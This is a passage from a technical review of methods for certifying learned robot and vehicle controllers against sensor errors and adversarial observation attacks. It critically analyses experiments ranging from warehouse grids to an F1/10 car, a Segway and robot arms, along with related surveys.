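Smoothing has a more direct drawback. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) simulates four robots crossing an 8-by-8 grid, a much simplified warehouse. Each robot sees the 5-by-5 block of cells around it, in three layers of zeros and ones that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. At each step it waits or moves one cell. All four robots use the same policy, trained by reinforcement learning. One wrong move can block a neighbour and jam the whole team.

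The success rate is the share of robots that reach their goals within 64 steps. Ahmed tested 21 combinations, each pairing a type of attack or noise with a strength.

| Policy | No attack | Average under attack | Worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Trained under attack | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Trained under attack, then for a larger radius | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
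| Copied from an attack-trained policy, with a larger radius as the aim | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The success rates and the radii are for different controllers. The radii are for a smoothed policy, which takes the most common action over many noisy copies of the observation. Smoothing lowers success without an attack to about 65% for all the policies, so Ahmed deploys the unsmoothed policy, which the certificate does not cover, and uses the radius only to compare training methods.

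The size of the drop is surprising, because the best policy kept a success rate above 70% under every attack tested, including random noise. The drop may be this large because the standard smoothing procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close. A robot that waits each time could delay the others.

Even a team that accepted the lower success rate would gain little protection. A phantom obstacle changes a 0 to a 1, an error of L2 size 1, which is seven times the best policy's average certified radius. The attacks that changed all 75 numbers by up to 0.2 had an L2 size of up to 1.7. With noise of 0.1 and 500 copies, no policy can have a certified radius above 0.22, even if every copy leads to the same action.

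The policy in the last row nearly reached the maximum radius of 0.22, yet it did worst of the four in every test of success. It learned to copy a more robust policy's actions on recorded runs, then reached situations that were not in those runs. Its actions were stable but often wrong. When Ahmed instead added a reward with a small weight for a larger radius on the policy's own current runs, success under attack improved with almost no drawback.

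The attack results are probably too optimistic as well. A one-step attack that changed each number by up to 0.2 cut the standard policy's success rate to 2.5%. A ten-step attack with the same limit and five random starts left it at 72.5%, although a longer search should lower the rate at least as much. Both attacks are designed only to change a robot's next action, not to find the change most likely to cause a jam. Ahmed does not claim to have found the true worst case.

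### Deciding when to repair a machine

Li, Panda and Xiang certify the smoothed policy that actually makes the decisions, but on a problem where the policy observes a single number. A machine's wear rises from 0 to 10. At each inspection, the policy either does nothing, at no cost, or orders a repair, which costs 2 and restores the machine to new. If wear reaches 9, a repair is compulsory and costs 5. The published formula for wear stops at level 8, presumably by mistake, since the compulsory repair could then never happen. A reading that is too low can delay a repair until it becomes compulsory and costs more.

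Their certificate puts a lower bound on a measure that penalizes unpredictable results:

U = (1/β) log E[ exp(βX) ]

X is the total reward, which here is the negative of the total cost, and β is a negative number that sets the degree of caution. For β near zero, U is roughly the average of X plus β/2 times its variance. Suppose one policy always has a total cost of 2, while another has a total cost of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of −2. With β = −0.6, U is still −2 for the first policy but −2.99 for the second.

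The method extends the optimization approach of Mu and colleagues. For errors whose absolute sizes add up to at most ε over the whole run, it relies on a limit on how much false readings can change the probability of any event:

2Φ( ε/2σ ) − 1

With smoothing noise σ = 0.5, the share of runs in which the machine avoids a compulsory repair can fall by at most 38 percentage points for an error budget of 0.5, and by at most 68 for a budget of 1. If the machine avoids a repair in 95% of runs with correct readings, it is therefore guaranteed to do so in only 27% for a budget of 1. The formula of Kumar and colleagues raises this guarantee to 36%. But a single reading that is wrong by one wear level uses up the whole budget of 1.

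The derivation assumes that only the first reading is wrong, but the certificates should hold without this assumption, because the proof by Kumar and colleagues reduces errors at every step to that case.

Li, Panda and Xiang publish the certified bounds as curves rather than numbers. The bounds fall as the error budget grows. Policies trained with some caution generally have higher bounds than those trained on average cost alone, especially for large budgets, but beyond a certain point more caution lowers the bounds. In the machine problem this happens at β = −0.8, and the same pattern appears in Cartpole and in a simulated moon landing.

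In the machine problem, the best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and cautious training lowers that threshold. In the underlying model, wear increases by an average of about 0.2 per inspection at level 1, compared with 1.5 at level 8. With a lower threshold, delaying a repair by one inspection therefore matters little, because wear is still increasing slowly.

But repairing earlier also means repairing more often. With the published wear rates, a policy that repairs at level 3 does so about once in 20 inspections and costs 0.10 per inspection, while one that repairs at level 1 costs about 0.17. A policy that repairs at every inspection is unaffected by false readings, but it costs 2 per inspection.

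A certified bound on total reward falls when the policy becomes too cautious, because this excessive caution reduces the reward. The certified radius in the warehouse study and the limit on the arm's commands don't measure that loss. Both can improve while the robot gets worse at its task, so they should be reported with a success rate.

### Certifying the decision to deploy

In process control, the closest work to a certificate covers the decision to use a policy, not how the policy responds to each sensor reading. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers on two simulated plants. One is a paper machine with 18 sensors, whose product must stay within 2% of its target weight and 1.5% of its target moisture. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables.

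The user first specifies a mix of operating conditions, 70% normal and 30% stressed. On the paper machine, the stresses are noise, delay and drift. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions drawn from this mix. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the policy in simulation, choosing conditions near the boundary between success and failure that are also likely in the agreed mix.
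2. Use the results to predict whether the policy is unsafe.
3. Add a safety margin to the prediction, calculated from 500 other policies whose failure rates are known.
4. Approve the policy, reject it or abstain. After an abstention, a conventional controller runs the plant.

The guarantee is that at most 10% of the policies examined will be both unsafe and approved. It again uses a form of conformal prediction, but with whole policies as the samples. In the tests, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method, and 88.6% of policies received a definite answer. Choosing conditions near the boundary also saved computing time, because it required 152 simulated runs instead of 280 to 320.

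The 10% limit applies to unsafe approvals as a share of all policies examined. If the method approved half of the policies, up to a fifth of those approved could be unsafe. The definition of "safe" is also lenient. A policy that never fails in normal conditions could fail in one in six stressed conditions and still count as safe.

This approach gives no protection against an attacker, or against drift that is more common than the agreed mix assumes. Unlike smoothing, it can include delay and drift, and it adds no noise to the controller's input, so it does not make an approved policy worse at its task.

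Other process-control tests only measure performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a controller trained with TD3 recovered from a disturbance in about 3.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a conventional controller. It also kept its output steadier than the other controllers once measurement noise began. These results do not bound the effect of a different error.

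### Assembly and other robot tasks without a certificate

The evidence for robotic assembly also comes from trials rather than proofs. In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) trained policies to insert plugs into sockets of 100 different shapes. Reinforcement learning alone succeeded in only 38% of simulated attempts. The average success rate rose to 82% when they simulated taking each pair of parts apart, reversed the path, and gave the policy an extra reward for following it. They also added random errors to the reported position of the socket during training.

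They then tried 20 of the assemblies on a real arm, ten times each, with errors of up to 2 mm in each direction added to the observations. The gap between plug and socket was only 0.5 to 1 mm. The arm succeeded in 86.5% of attempts, compared with 90.7% in simulation. A single policy for all 20 assemblies succeeded in 84.5%. These are good results for research hardware without a force sensor, but failing one attempt in seven would often stop a production line.

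A certificate that the action stays the same would be of little use for this task. The position error is larger than the gap, so no single movement works for every possible socket position, and the arm has to adjust as the parts touch. A useful proof would have to cover that whole process, including friction and slipping parts, which Tang and colleagues name as a typical cause of failure.

*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to further train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into robot commands. The model had already learned from demonstrations. One added penalty discourages commands that change too sharply when the picture changes slightly, and another discourages large changes in behaviour between training updates. The table shows success rates on LIBERO tasks with five kinds of altered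 picture.

| Method | Shifted | Rotated | Colour changed | Partly covered | Partly erased | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA | 42.1% | 82.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.9% | 82.5% |
| RIPT-VLA, reinforcement learning without the penalties | 39.5% | 79.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitation only | 40.2% | 75.1% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.4% | 80.6% |

The average gain over the next-best method is 1.7 percentage points. Three of the five changes barely affect any of these models, while a shifted picture makes all of them fail more than half the time. The penalties helped more when the researchers combined a rotated picture with noise in the robot's movements. In that test, a version of RobustVLA that increased the noise gradually during training reached 82.1%, compared with 78.2% for RIPT-VLA.

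Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward lost to false observations, but it grows exponentially with the length of the task. If small differences in the robot's state can grow by 5% per step, the bound contains a factor of about 17,000 after 200 steps. The bound supports the choice of penalty but is too loose to use as a certificate.

Picture shifts were much less harmful in *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 80 simulated household tasks. The three models tested on it learned from demonstrations. With blur, altered lighting and shifts of up to 5 pixels, the best model's success rate on 12 of the tasks rose from 65% to 69%, though the increase may be partly chance. The simulator draws a new shift for every frame, so the errors resemble vibration rather than a camera knocked out of place.

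Obstacles reduced performance far more than altered pictures did. Across all 80 tasks, they lowered the best model's success rate from 70% to 61% and raised the share of runs with a collision from 12% to 32%. A collision here means the robot moved another object by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than about 6°, or pressed on furniture with more than 10 newtons. The camera pictures were correct in these runs, so a certificate against false readings would not have applied.

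In runs with obstacles, about one in five successes included a collision. An ordinary success rate, like the one used for the 85% rule in the camera study, would still count those runs as successes.

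## Experiments on physical cars and robots

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested how well a proof about a modelled car applies to a real one. They trained steering policies by reinforcement learning, tried to prove that each would keep a modelled car away from the walls, and then used the policies to drive a real car.

### A verified racing car

The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. It drives along a hallway and takes a right-angled turn. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along up to 1,081 rays. Ten times a second, the policy receives some of these distances and chooses a steering angle of up to 15° to either side. The throttle is fixed, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

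The policy earns 10 points for every step without a crash and loses 100 for a crash. Outside the turns, it also receives a small penalty that grows with the square of the steering angle, because smooth steering is easier to verify. Ivanov and colleagues trained policies with two algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3, which trains two Q-value networks instead of one to make learning more stable.

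The proof must show that the car stays more than 0.3 m from every wall for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take the turn. The car may start anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway. The verification tool Verisig divided this range into strips 5 mm wide and calculated reachable sets for each strip. If the proof failed, it used strips of 2 mm and then 1 mm.

| LiDAR rays | Policies | Verified | Processor time per proof |
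|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 | About 42 to 115 hours |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 4 mm of the starting range | About 330 hours |
| 61 | 2 | 0 | Stopped without a result |

The rays are the main difficulty because, near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls depending on exactly where the car is, and the proof has to cover both cases. The policy network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time.

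With 21 rays, neighbouring rays are 11.5° apart, so the gap between them is 1 m at a distance of 5 m, compared with about 2 cm for the full scan. The wider spacing is good enough for an empty hallway, but a chair could stand between two rays.

The proof also assumes a perfect LiDAR. Each distance follows exactly from the positions of the car and the walls, so the perturbation set contains only the true reading. The certificate covers uncertainty about the car's starting position but not sensor errors.

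### What happened in the hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a ray bounces off such a surface, the LiDAR detects nothing there. For a car in the middle of a hallway 1.5 m wide, the measured distance to the wall beside it can jump from 0.75 m to the maximum range of 5 m.

Ivanov and colleagues ran each of the twelve 21-ray policies ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table groups the runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

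| Policies | Number | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verified | 7 | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| All unverified | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| TD3, verified | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, unverified | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, verified | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, unverified | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The verified policies never crash in the model, but they crashed in 6 of 70 runs in the real hallway, even with the surfaces covered. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults that they could not eliminate. The true crash rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. The crash count may also understate how often the car violated the property they proved, because that property forbids coming within 10 cm of a wall, and such runs are counted here as safe.

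Ivanov and colleagues conclude that in the covered hallway, verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance". The runs do not support this, because the unverified policies did about as well. The two groups differed by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The unverified policies are not necessarily unsafe, since verification ran out of time for four of the five and the software crashed on the fifth. The covered runs do support the conclusion that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when there are few reflections.

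With the surfaces uncovered, the verified policies succeeded more often than the unverified ones, 67% against 58%, but only because more of them were trained with TD3. The TD3 policies succeeded 90% of the time, with or without a proof. Among the DDPG policies, the verified ones did much worse than the unverified ones, although this compares only two policies with four. If verification made no difference, two policies picked at random from these six would do as badly about one time in five.

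The training algorithm mattered far more. With the surfaces uncovered, TD3 policies were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG policies in 22 of 60. Runs with the same policy tend to turn out alike, so it is better to treat the sample size as twelve policies than as 120 runs. Even so, each of the six TD3 policies did better than every one of the six DDPG policies. If the algorithm made no difference, one group would beat the other this completely only about 0.2% of the time.

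Ivanov and colleagues suggest that policies needing narrower strips may be more sensitive to their inputs. This fits the results, because all five TD3 proofs worked with 5 mm strips, while both DDPG proofs needed 2 mm. The difficulty of a proof might therefore indicate robustness better than whether the proof succeeds. However, strip width and training algorithm coincide exactly among the verified policies, so these data cannot separate the two explanations.

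Ten runs are too few to estimate a policy's crash rate precisely. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a crash. Those 300 runs would take only 35 minutes of driving, not counting the return to the start, so a much more informative experiment would be practical with a small car.

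### Adding the missing rays to the model

A limit on the size of each error describes missing rays poorly, because it would have to exceed 4 m on a sensor with a range of 5 m, which would leave the policy with almost no information. Limiting the number of missing rays is more natural, but there are about 28,000 ways to lose up to five rays out of 21, and a different set could disappear at every step.

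Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays around the turn. They then tried to train a policy that could cope with such faults, but neither algorithm produced one.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used recordings of 115 of the real runs to learn where rays disappear. Their method has three parts:

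1. The original LiDAR model calculates the correct distances for a given position.
2. A network predicts which rays the hallway would reflect away, and sets those distances to the maximum range.
3. A second network, the denoiser, estimates the correct distances from the faulty scan and passes them to the policy.

With this system, they verified that one of the TD3 policies takes the turn safely from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range. They split the proof into 8,236 pieces and ran them on many processors. Each piece took about three hours on average, for a total of 2.8 years of processor time. The earlier proof for the same policy, without missing rays, took about 90 hours.

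This certificate covers wrong readings, but only in the pattern that the network learned from one hallway. The network used in the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans. Waite and colleagues had too few runs to set any aside for testing, so they measured this accuracy on the training scans. On average, the policy steered similarly on modelled and real scans, but the difference sometimes reached the full 30° between hard left and hard right.

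They also compared crash rates, without the denoiser. The table combines their results with those of Ivanov and colleagues.

| Policy | Missing rays in simulation | Safe runs, simulation | Safe runs, real hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | Five at random | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | Five at random | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | Five at random | 75% | 9 of 10 |
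| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | Five at random | 83% | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | Learned pattern | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | Learned pattern | 29% | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | Learned pattern | 92% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | Learned pattern | 98% | 9 of 10 |

Both simulations separate the good policies from the bad ones, so they are useful for deciding which policies to test on the real car. They seem to overestimate how well the worst policies drive. If the simulated crash-free rates of 24% and 29% were correct, the chance of crashing in all ten real runs would be about 6% and 3%, respectively. For the better policies, ten real runs are too few to tell whether the simulations are accurate.

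Waite and colleagues left testing on the real car to future work. Two later studies of the same task used simulated cars. Geng, Waite and colleagues replaced the learned policy with a fixed steering rule. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) kept one of the DDPG policies and built an alarm that warns of a collision but does not prevent it. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested on a real car the policy that Waite and colleagues verified.

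The alarm predicts the car's next five positions from the last five and calculates how close the car will come to a wall. It then subtracts a safety margin and sounds if the result is less than 0.3 m. The margin is set by adaptive conformal prediction, which widens it after each prediction that overestimated the distance and narrows it slightly after each one that did not. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this method does not require new runs to resemble the calibration runs. The missing rays made them differ too much even for robust conformal prediction.

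The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. With the published settings, the margin is large enough in at least 79.5% of steps on average over a 200-step run, and this figure approaches 90% as the run gets longer. Because this is an average, the misses can cluster, and Lin and colleagues observed sudden drops at difficult places such as sharp corners.

With five LiDAR rays missing, the alarm caught 56% of dangerous situations. After Lin and colleagues retrained its prediction network on runs with large errors, it caught 94%, on average nearly half a second in advance. About a quarter of its alarms were false. A car that met a new kind of fault would have only the 56% rate until the network was retrained. The alarm also needs an exact map and the car's exact position, which a car with a faulty LiDAR may not have.

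### Filters that allow for a wrong position

A *safety filter*, such as He and colleagues' safety mask, checks each action before the machine carries it out and changes any that would break a safety condition. This avoids having to prove anything about a large policy network, but the information the filter uses has to be correct.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this idea to the F1/10 car. While the car is driving, the method calculates reachable sets for the chosen steering command, and a fallback controller takes over if the command could be unsafe. One of the controllers checked this way was trained by imitation learning.

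A *control barrier function* is a quicker test. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. Suppose a vehicle must not cross a line 2 m ahead of its starting point. If x is its position, then h = 2 − x, and the filter requires

speed ≤ α(2 − x)

With α = 1 per second, the vehicle may travel at 1 m/s when 1 m from the line and at 0.5 m/s when 0.5 m away, so it slows to a stop before crossing. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a test on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safety condition limited its lean to 15° from upright, and the Segway met this condition only when the filter was on.

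This rule fails if the position is wrong. A sensor that places the vehicle 0.4 m too far back lets it keep moving until it is 0.4 m past the line. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore subtract the most that an error of size ε could change the result. For the simple vehicle, with x̂ as the measured position, the rule becomes

speed ≤ α(2 − x̂ − ε)

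With ε = 0.4 m, the vehicle stops at the line in the worst case and 0.4 m short of it if the reading is correct.

A real Segway is harder to stop because it has to roll forward slightly before it can lean back and brake, so the filter also checks that a backup manoeuvre over the next second would keep the vehicle behind the line. Cosner and colleagues ran the filter on the Segway's own computer 250 times a second. The position came from a camera that tracks its own movement. They chose ε = 0.4 m using a motion-capture system, which they treated as accurate.

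The Segway drove towards the line at 1 m/s. With the ordinary filter, it crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed behind the line. With the robust filter, the Segway itself stayed behind the line. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) tests a related method in simulation, using errors that always make the machine appear safer than it is.

Of these experiments, this one most closely matches a certificate to a physical sensor error, since the theorem covers lasting errors as well as random ones. But the published comparison shows only one run with each filter. The error limit comes from measurements. Position estimates of this type usually drift with distance, so a limit that holds over a few metres may not hold over a kilometre. Some of the constants in the theorem come from the steepest slope found in a sample of simulated states, and the true maximum could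 be higher. The Segway followed a driver's speed commands through a conventional controller. The filter could supervise a learned policy in the same way, but Cosner and colleagues did not test one.

### A learned filter on a small car

Barrier functions are difficult to design by hand for complicated machines. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train a neural network instead. For a racing car, the network estimates the smallest safety margin the car would reach if it drove as well as possible while an opponent disturbed it as much as allowed. A negative value means the opponent can force a collision.

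During a drive, the filter considers many possible commands and predicts the network's value for the state each would lead to. It keeps the commands that don't make the value fall too fast and picks the one closest to the driving controller's command. If none qualifies, a learned recovery policy takes over. The filter also subtracts a safety margin calculated from sampled runs, so any guarantee is statistical and depends on the simulator.

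In simulation, the filtered car had no collisions in 50 runs of 40 seconds, averaging over 9 m/s. Without the filter, about half of the runs ended in a collision. The researchers then adapted the network to smaller tracks and tested it on a small remote-controlled car, on a track not used in training.

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Laps | 10 | Part of 1 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 |
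| Average speed | 1.07 m/s | Not stated |

The filter clearly helped, but ten laps are too few to rule out occasional failures. If laps are independent, the true collision rate could be as high as one in four laps. Only the filter was learned; the driving controller was a conventional planner set up to drive aggressively.

More importantly for sensor errors, Feng and colleagues used the car's own LiDAR only during a slow first lap, to map the track, and then tracked the car's position with a motion-capture system. The LiDAR produced only seven scans a second, and its position estimate drifted at higher speeds. A laptop beside the track did all the calculations and sent commands over WiFi, which delayed them by about 50 ms. The car moves up to 7.5 cm in that time.

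In training, the opponent could introduce errors in the physics by pushing the car sideways and weakening its steering and acceleration. Feng and colleagues expected this training to help with unfamiliar observations and modelling errors too, and the car coped with the delay. But if the filter's estimate of the car's position is off by 30 cm, it evaluates the wrong state, and the method does not limit the resulting harm. The test therefore supports the filter's ability to handle imperfect dynamics but does not show how it would perform with the sensor that failed.

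### Filtering a robot arm's movements

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, built a filter for robot arms that needs no learned safety function. It works with the arm's joint angles and a virtual copy of the scene:

1. Sample 1,024 positions that the arm could reach in the next step, and use a simulator to check which ones would cause a collision.
2. Cut away the parts of the region where collisions occur, and sample again.
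3. Repeat until a statistical test indicates that at most 2% of the remaining region would cause a collision, with a confidence of 99.5%.
4. If the policy's movement could leave this region, shorten it without changing its direction.
5. If the test still fails after 12 rounds, move the arm towards the centre of the region.

They compared it in simulation with an earlier filter, RAIL, on a task where an arm picks up a can from a cluttered bin and drops it into another.

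| | Success | Share of steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

These results are far better than the guarantee requires. A collision in 2% of steps would mean about 21 colliding steps in an average run. Even this guarantee holds only if the arm is equally likely to move to any point in the region. A policy that keeps heading for an obstacle will choose points near the edge, where the remaining collisions probably are. The confidence figure is also slightly too high, because the paper's formula requires at least 2,119 samples per test for these settings.

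For the hardware test, Beaudin and colleagues trained a policy on 100 human demonstrations of picking up an object and placing it in a bin. They then put an obstacle in the robot arm's usual path and ran 25 trials in each condition.

| | Success | Runs with a collision | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 64% | Not measured | 49 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 52% | 100% | 54 s |
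| Obstacle, with X-Safe | 44% | 0% | 97 s |

The filter prevented every collision, but successful runs took almost twice as long, mostly because the arm moved more slowly around the obstacle. In the failed runs, the policy kept steering the arm towards the obstacle and the filter kept moving it away.

In these runs, the filter received the obstacle's true position. In another 20 runs, it used a position estimated from a camera, and the researchers enlarged the obstacle by 2 mm to allow for calibration error. The arm again had no collisions, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The policy received separate camera images, and errors in those could not have invalidated the filter's guarantee.

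The method therefore covers any mistake by the policy but very few mistakes about the scene. It assumes that the filter knows every obstacle's size and position, and that obstacles stay still except for occasional changes that the perception system detects. If a camera shifts by 1 cm, the 2 mm allowance is too small. As with the safety mask, the filter does not protect an object that the perception system misses. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles, such as people, to future work.

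### Full-size cars and production robots

It is also unclear whether anyone has run a certified learned policy on a full-size car or a production-line robot. These experiments used two small cars, a Segway and a robot arm in a pick-and-place test. Only the F1/10 study combined a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a proof about its closed-loop behaviour and a physical trial, and its proof assumed perfect lidar readings. A later proof allowed for missing rays but had no physical trial.

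TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network, is closer to a full-scale application, but Watson and colleagues analysed recorded data rather than testing a certified controller on an aircraft.

Several of the measured errors would be more serious on a full-size car. The small car travelled 7.5 cm during the 50 ms delay, but a car at 60 km/h would travel 83 cm. Motion capture is limited to the laboratory, so on a road the car would have to estimate its position from its own sensors. A 0.4 m allowance like the Segway's might be acceptable when stopping behind another car, but in a lane with only 0.5 m to spare on each side, it would leave 10 cm for steering.

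## What the surveys of applications report

Surveys might reveal certified controllers in vehicles or factories that reading individual experiments would miss. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, sort more than 50 papers on attacks and defences and ask which apply to cars. The survey is dated 2021 but cites papers from 2022. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, review training against an adversary, and their latest version cites papers from 2026. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover attacks and defences published between 2021 and 2025. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* provides a baseline from early 2022. Most of the research it describes concerns errors in the modelled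 physics rather than in sensor readings.

A method's absence from these surveys is weak evidence that it does not exist. Demontis and Schott and their colleagues do not explain how they chose their papers. Wu, Wang and colleagues selected work they considered representative, and the 2022 survey states that it does not cover everything.

| Survey | How it sorts attacks on observations | Vehicle and factory uses it names |
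|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | By the attacker's aim, knowledge and abilities, and by whether the attack happens during training or use | Driving, robot grasping |
| Schott and colleagues | By aim (changing the next action or lowering the total reward), method, and access to the network | Driving, robotics, energy and industrial control |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | As attacks on the state, separate from those on actions, rewards and the model | Driving, mobile robots, manufacturing |

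### Altered readings and altered roads

Demontis and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers painted black lines on a simulated street, and the car turned the wrong way. The camera correctly recorded the changed road, so the survey classifies this as an attack on the environment, not on the observation.

A certificate against wrong readings could still help if the picture with the lines fell inside the perturbation set around the picture without them, but this is unlikely. If the lines cover 1% of an 84 by 84 picture and change those pixels by half the brightness range, the change has an L2 size of 4.2 in every frame, far above the whole-game budgets at which CAMP showed clear gains.

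Schott and colleagues list more than 40 attacks that alter observations, many borrowed from work on image classifiers, and 12 that alter the physics. The least computationally demanding observation attacks need one forward and one backward pass through the network for each reading, while the most precise need thousands. Demontis and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the attacks on driving policies could run fast enough to harm a moving car.

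Speed may not be much of an obstacle for an attacker, however. Schott and colleagues describe universal perturbations, which an attacker calculates in advance and adds to every picture. They do less damage than errors tailored to each picture, but they are the same at every step, so they act like the lasting error of a miscalibrated sensor.

Some attacks may change only a limited number of values in an observation, but may change each one by any amount. This limit, a bound on the L0 norm, would be a suitable way to model the missing LiDAR rays in the F1/10 hallway.

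According to the survey, most researchers choose the size of the errors in adversarial training by trying several and keeping the one that gives the best results. That size reflects what the policy can learn to tolerate, which may have little to do with the sensor. A team could choose 5 cm this way and then fit a radar that is often wrong by 20 cm. A measured limit, like the one in the Segway test, is more informative for an engineer.

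### Applications as tests and as motivation

In the paragraph on driving in their applications section, Schott and colleagues cite only a study of stickers on road signs that fool image classifiers and a general survey of reinforcement learning for driving. Neither is a test of a robust driving policy. In the same paragraph, they call robust reinforcement learning "a principled approach to certify" acceptable performance. That is too strong for adversarial training, their survey's main subject, which Demontis and colleagues describe as heuristic and without formal guarantees.

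The section has better evidence for power grids, citing two 2021 papers that apply adversarial training to grid control. It also cites *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* for the same point, but this looks out of place because Demontis and colleagues list an earlier version as describing an attack on a driving policy. For falsified sensor readings, Schott and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on stabilizing a grid's frequency with electric vehicles.

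They argue that adversarial training can deal with altered actuator commands in industrial control, and cite a 2020 paper by Tan and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues classify that method as a defence against changed actions, so it addresses wrong commands to a machine rather than wrong sensor readings. Wu, Wang and colleagues mention manufacturing among the growing industries that make the research worthwhile.

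Demontis and colleagues give the most detail on driving. They found six attacks that researchers had tried on driving tasks:

- Two put patterns on the street.
- Two interfere with what the policy receives from its sensors or surroundings.
- One falsifies the rewards during training, so that the car takes a worse route.
- One plants a hidden trigger during training, so that certain positions and speeds of nearby cars cause a traffic jam or a crash.

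None of the six involved a real vehicle. Demontis and colleagues suggest that price may be the reason, since an autonomous car usually costs more than $20,000. A one-tenth-scale car like the F1/10 would be a cheaper start, but it would not meet another of their requirements, that a defence be tested together with all the other parts of the driving system. They cite a study in which fooling the object detector was not enough, because the car also tracks objects from one picture to the next. A certificate for the policy alone has a similar limitation, since it may cover errors that the tracker would have removed or leave out errors that the tracker introduces.

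The example closest to factory work in their survey is also an attack, in which a printed sticker in the camera's view could stop a robot from grasping objects. The attacker needed no access to the robot's sensors. The researchers designed the sticker to minimize the robot's total reward over 100 grasping attempts.

### Certified methods by testbed

Demontis and colleagues classify 20 papers on defences and describe six of them as provable. Three of the six deal with false rewards, two with changes in the environment and one with false observations. The defence against false observations trains a student network to copy a teacher's actions and penalizes sensitivity to small changes in the input. The survey mentions no certified radius for this defence.

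According to the survey, only one of the 20 defences had been tested on anything related to driving, and that was a toy navigation task. This defence is one of the provable methods, but it protects against false rewards during training, so it would not help a car with a faulty sensor.

These counts are too low. The survey omits CARRL, CROP and the policy smoothing of Kumar and colleagues, although all three date from 2020 or 2021 and the first two included driving tests. It also omits a 2018 paper by Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, which Schott and colleagues cite for adversarial training of driving policies.

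The survey also describes one of the six inconsistently. According to the text, it penalizes policies for reacting to altered observations, but the table lists it as dealing with a changed environment. The description in the text fits the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues, which is missing from the reference list.

Schott and colleagues also omit CARRL and CROP. They cite work by Zhang, Kumar, Nie and their respective colleagues, but not for its certificates. They credit Kumar and colleagues with combining the network's outputs for many noisy copies of an observation, but that is CROP's procedure.

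The survey covers one method that uses bounds similar to CARRL's during training. WocaR-RL estimates the worst reward that a limited observation error could cause and trains the policy to raise it, without simulating attacks. An attack can push a machine into situations far from those in training, where Schott and colleagues warn that the policy may remain vulnerable.

Wu, Wang and colleagues summarize the available defences as adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, detection and distillation, and do not mention certification. Distillation's place on this list is doubtful, because both of the other security surveys cite work showing that attackers can defeat defensive distillation in image classifiers.

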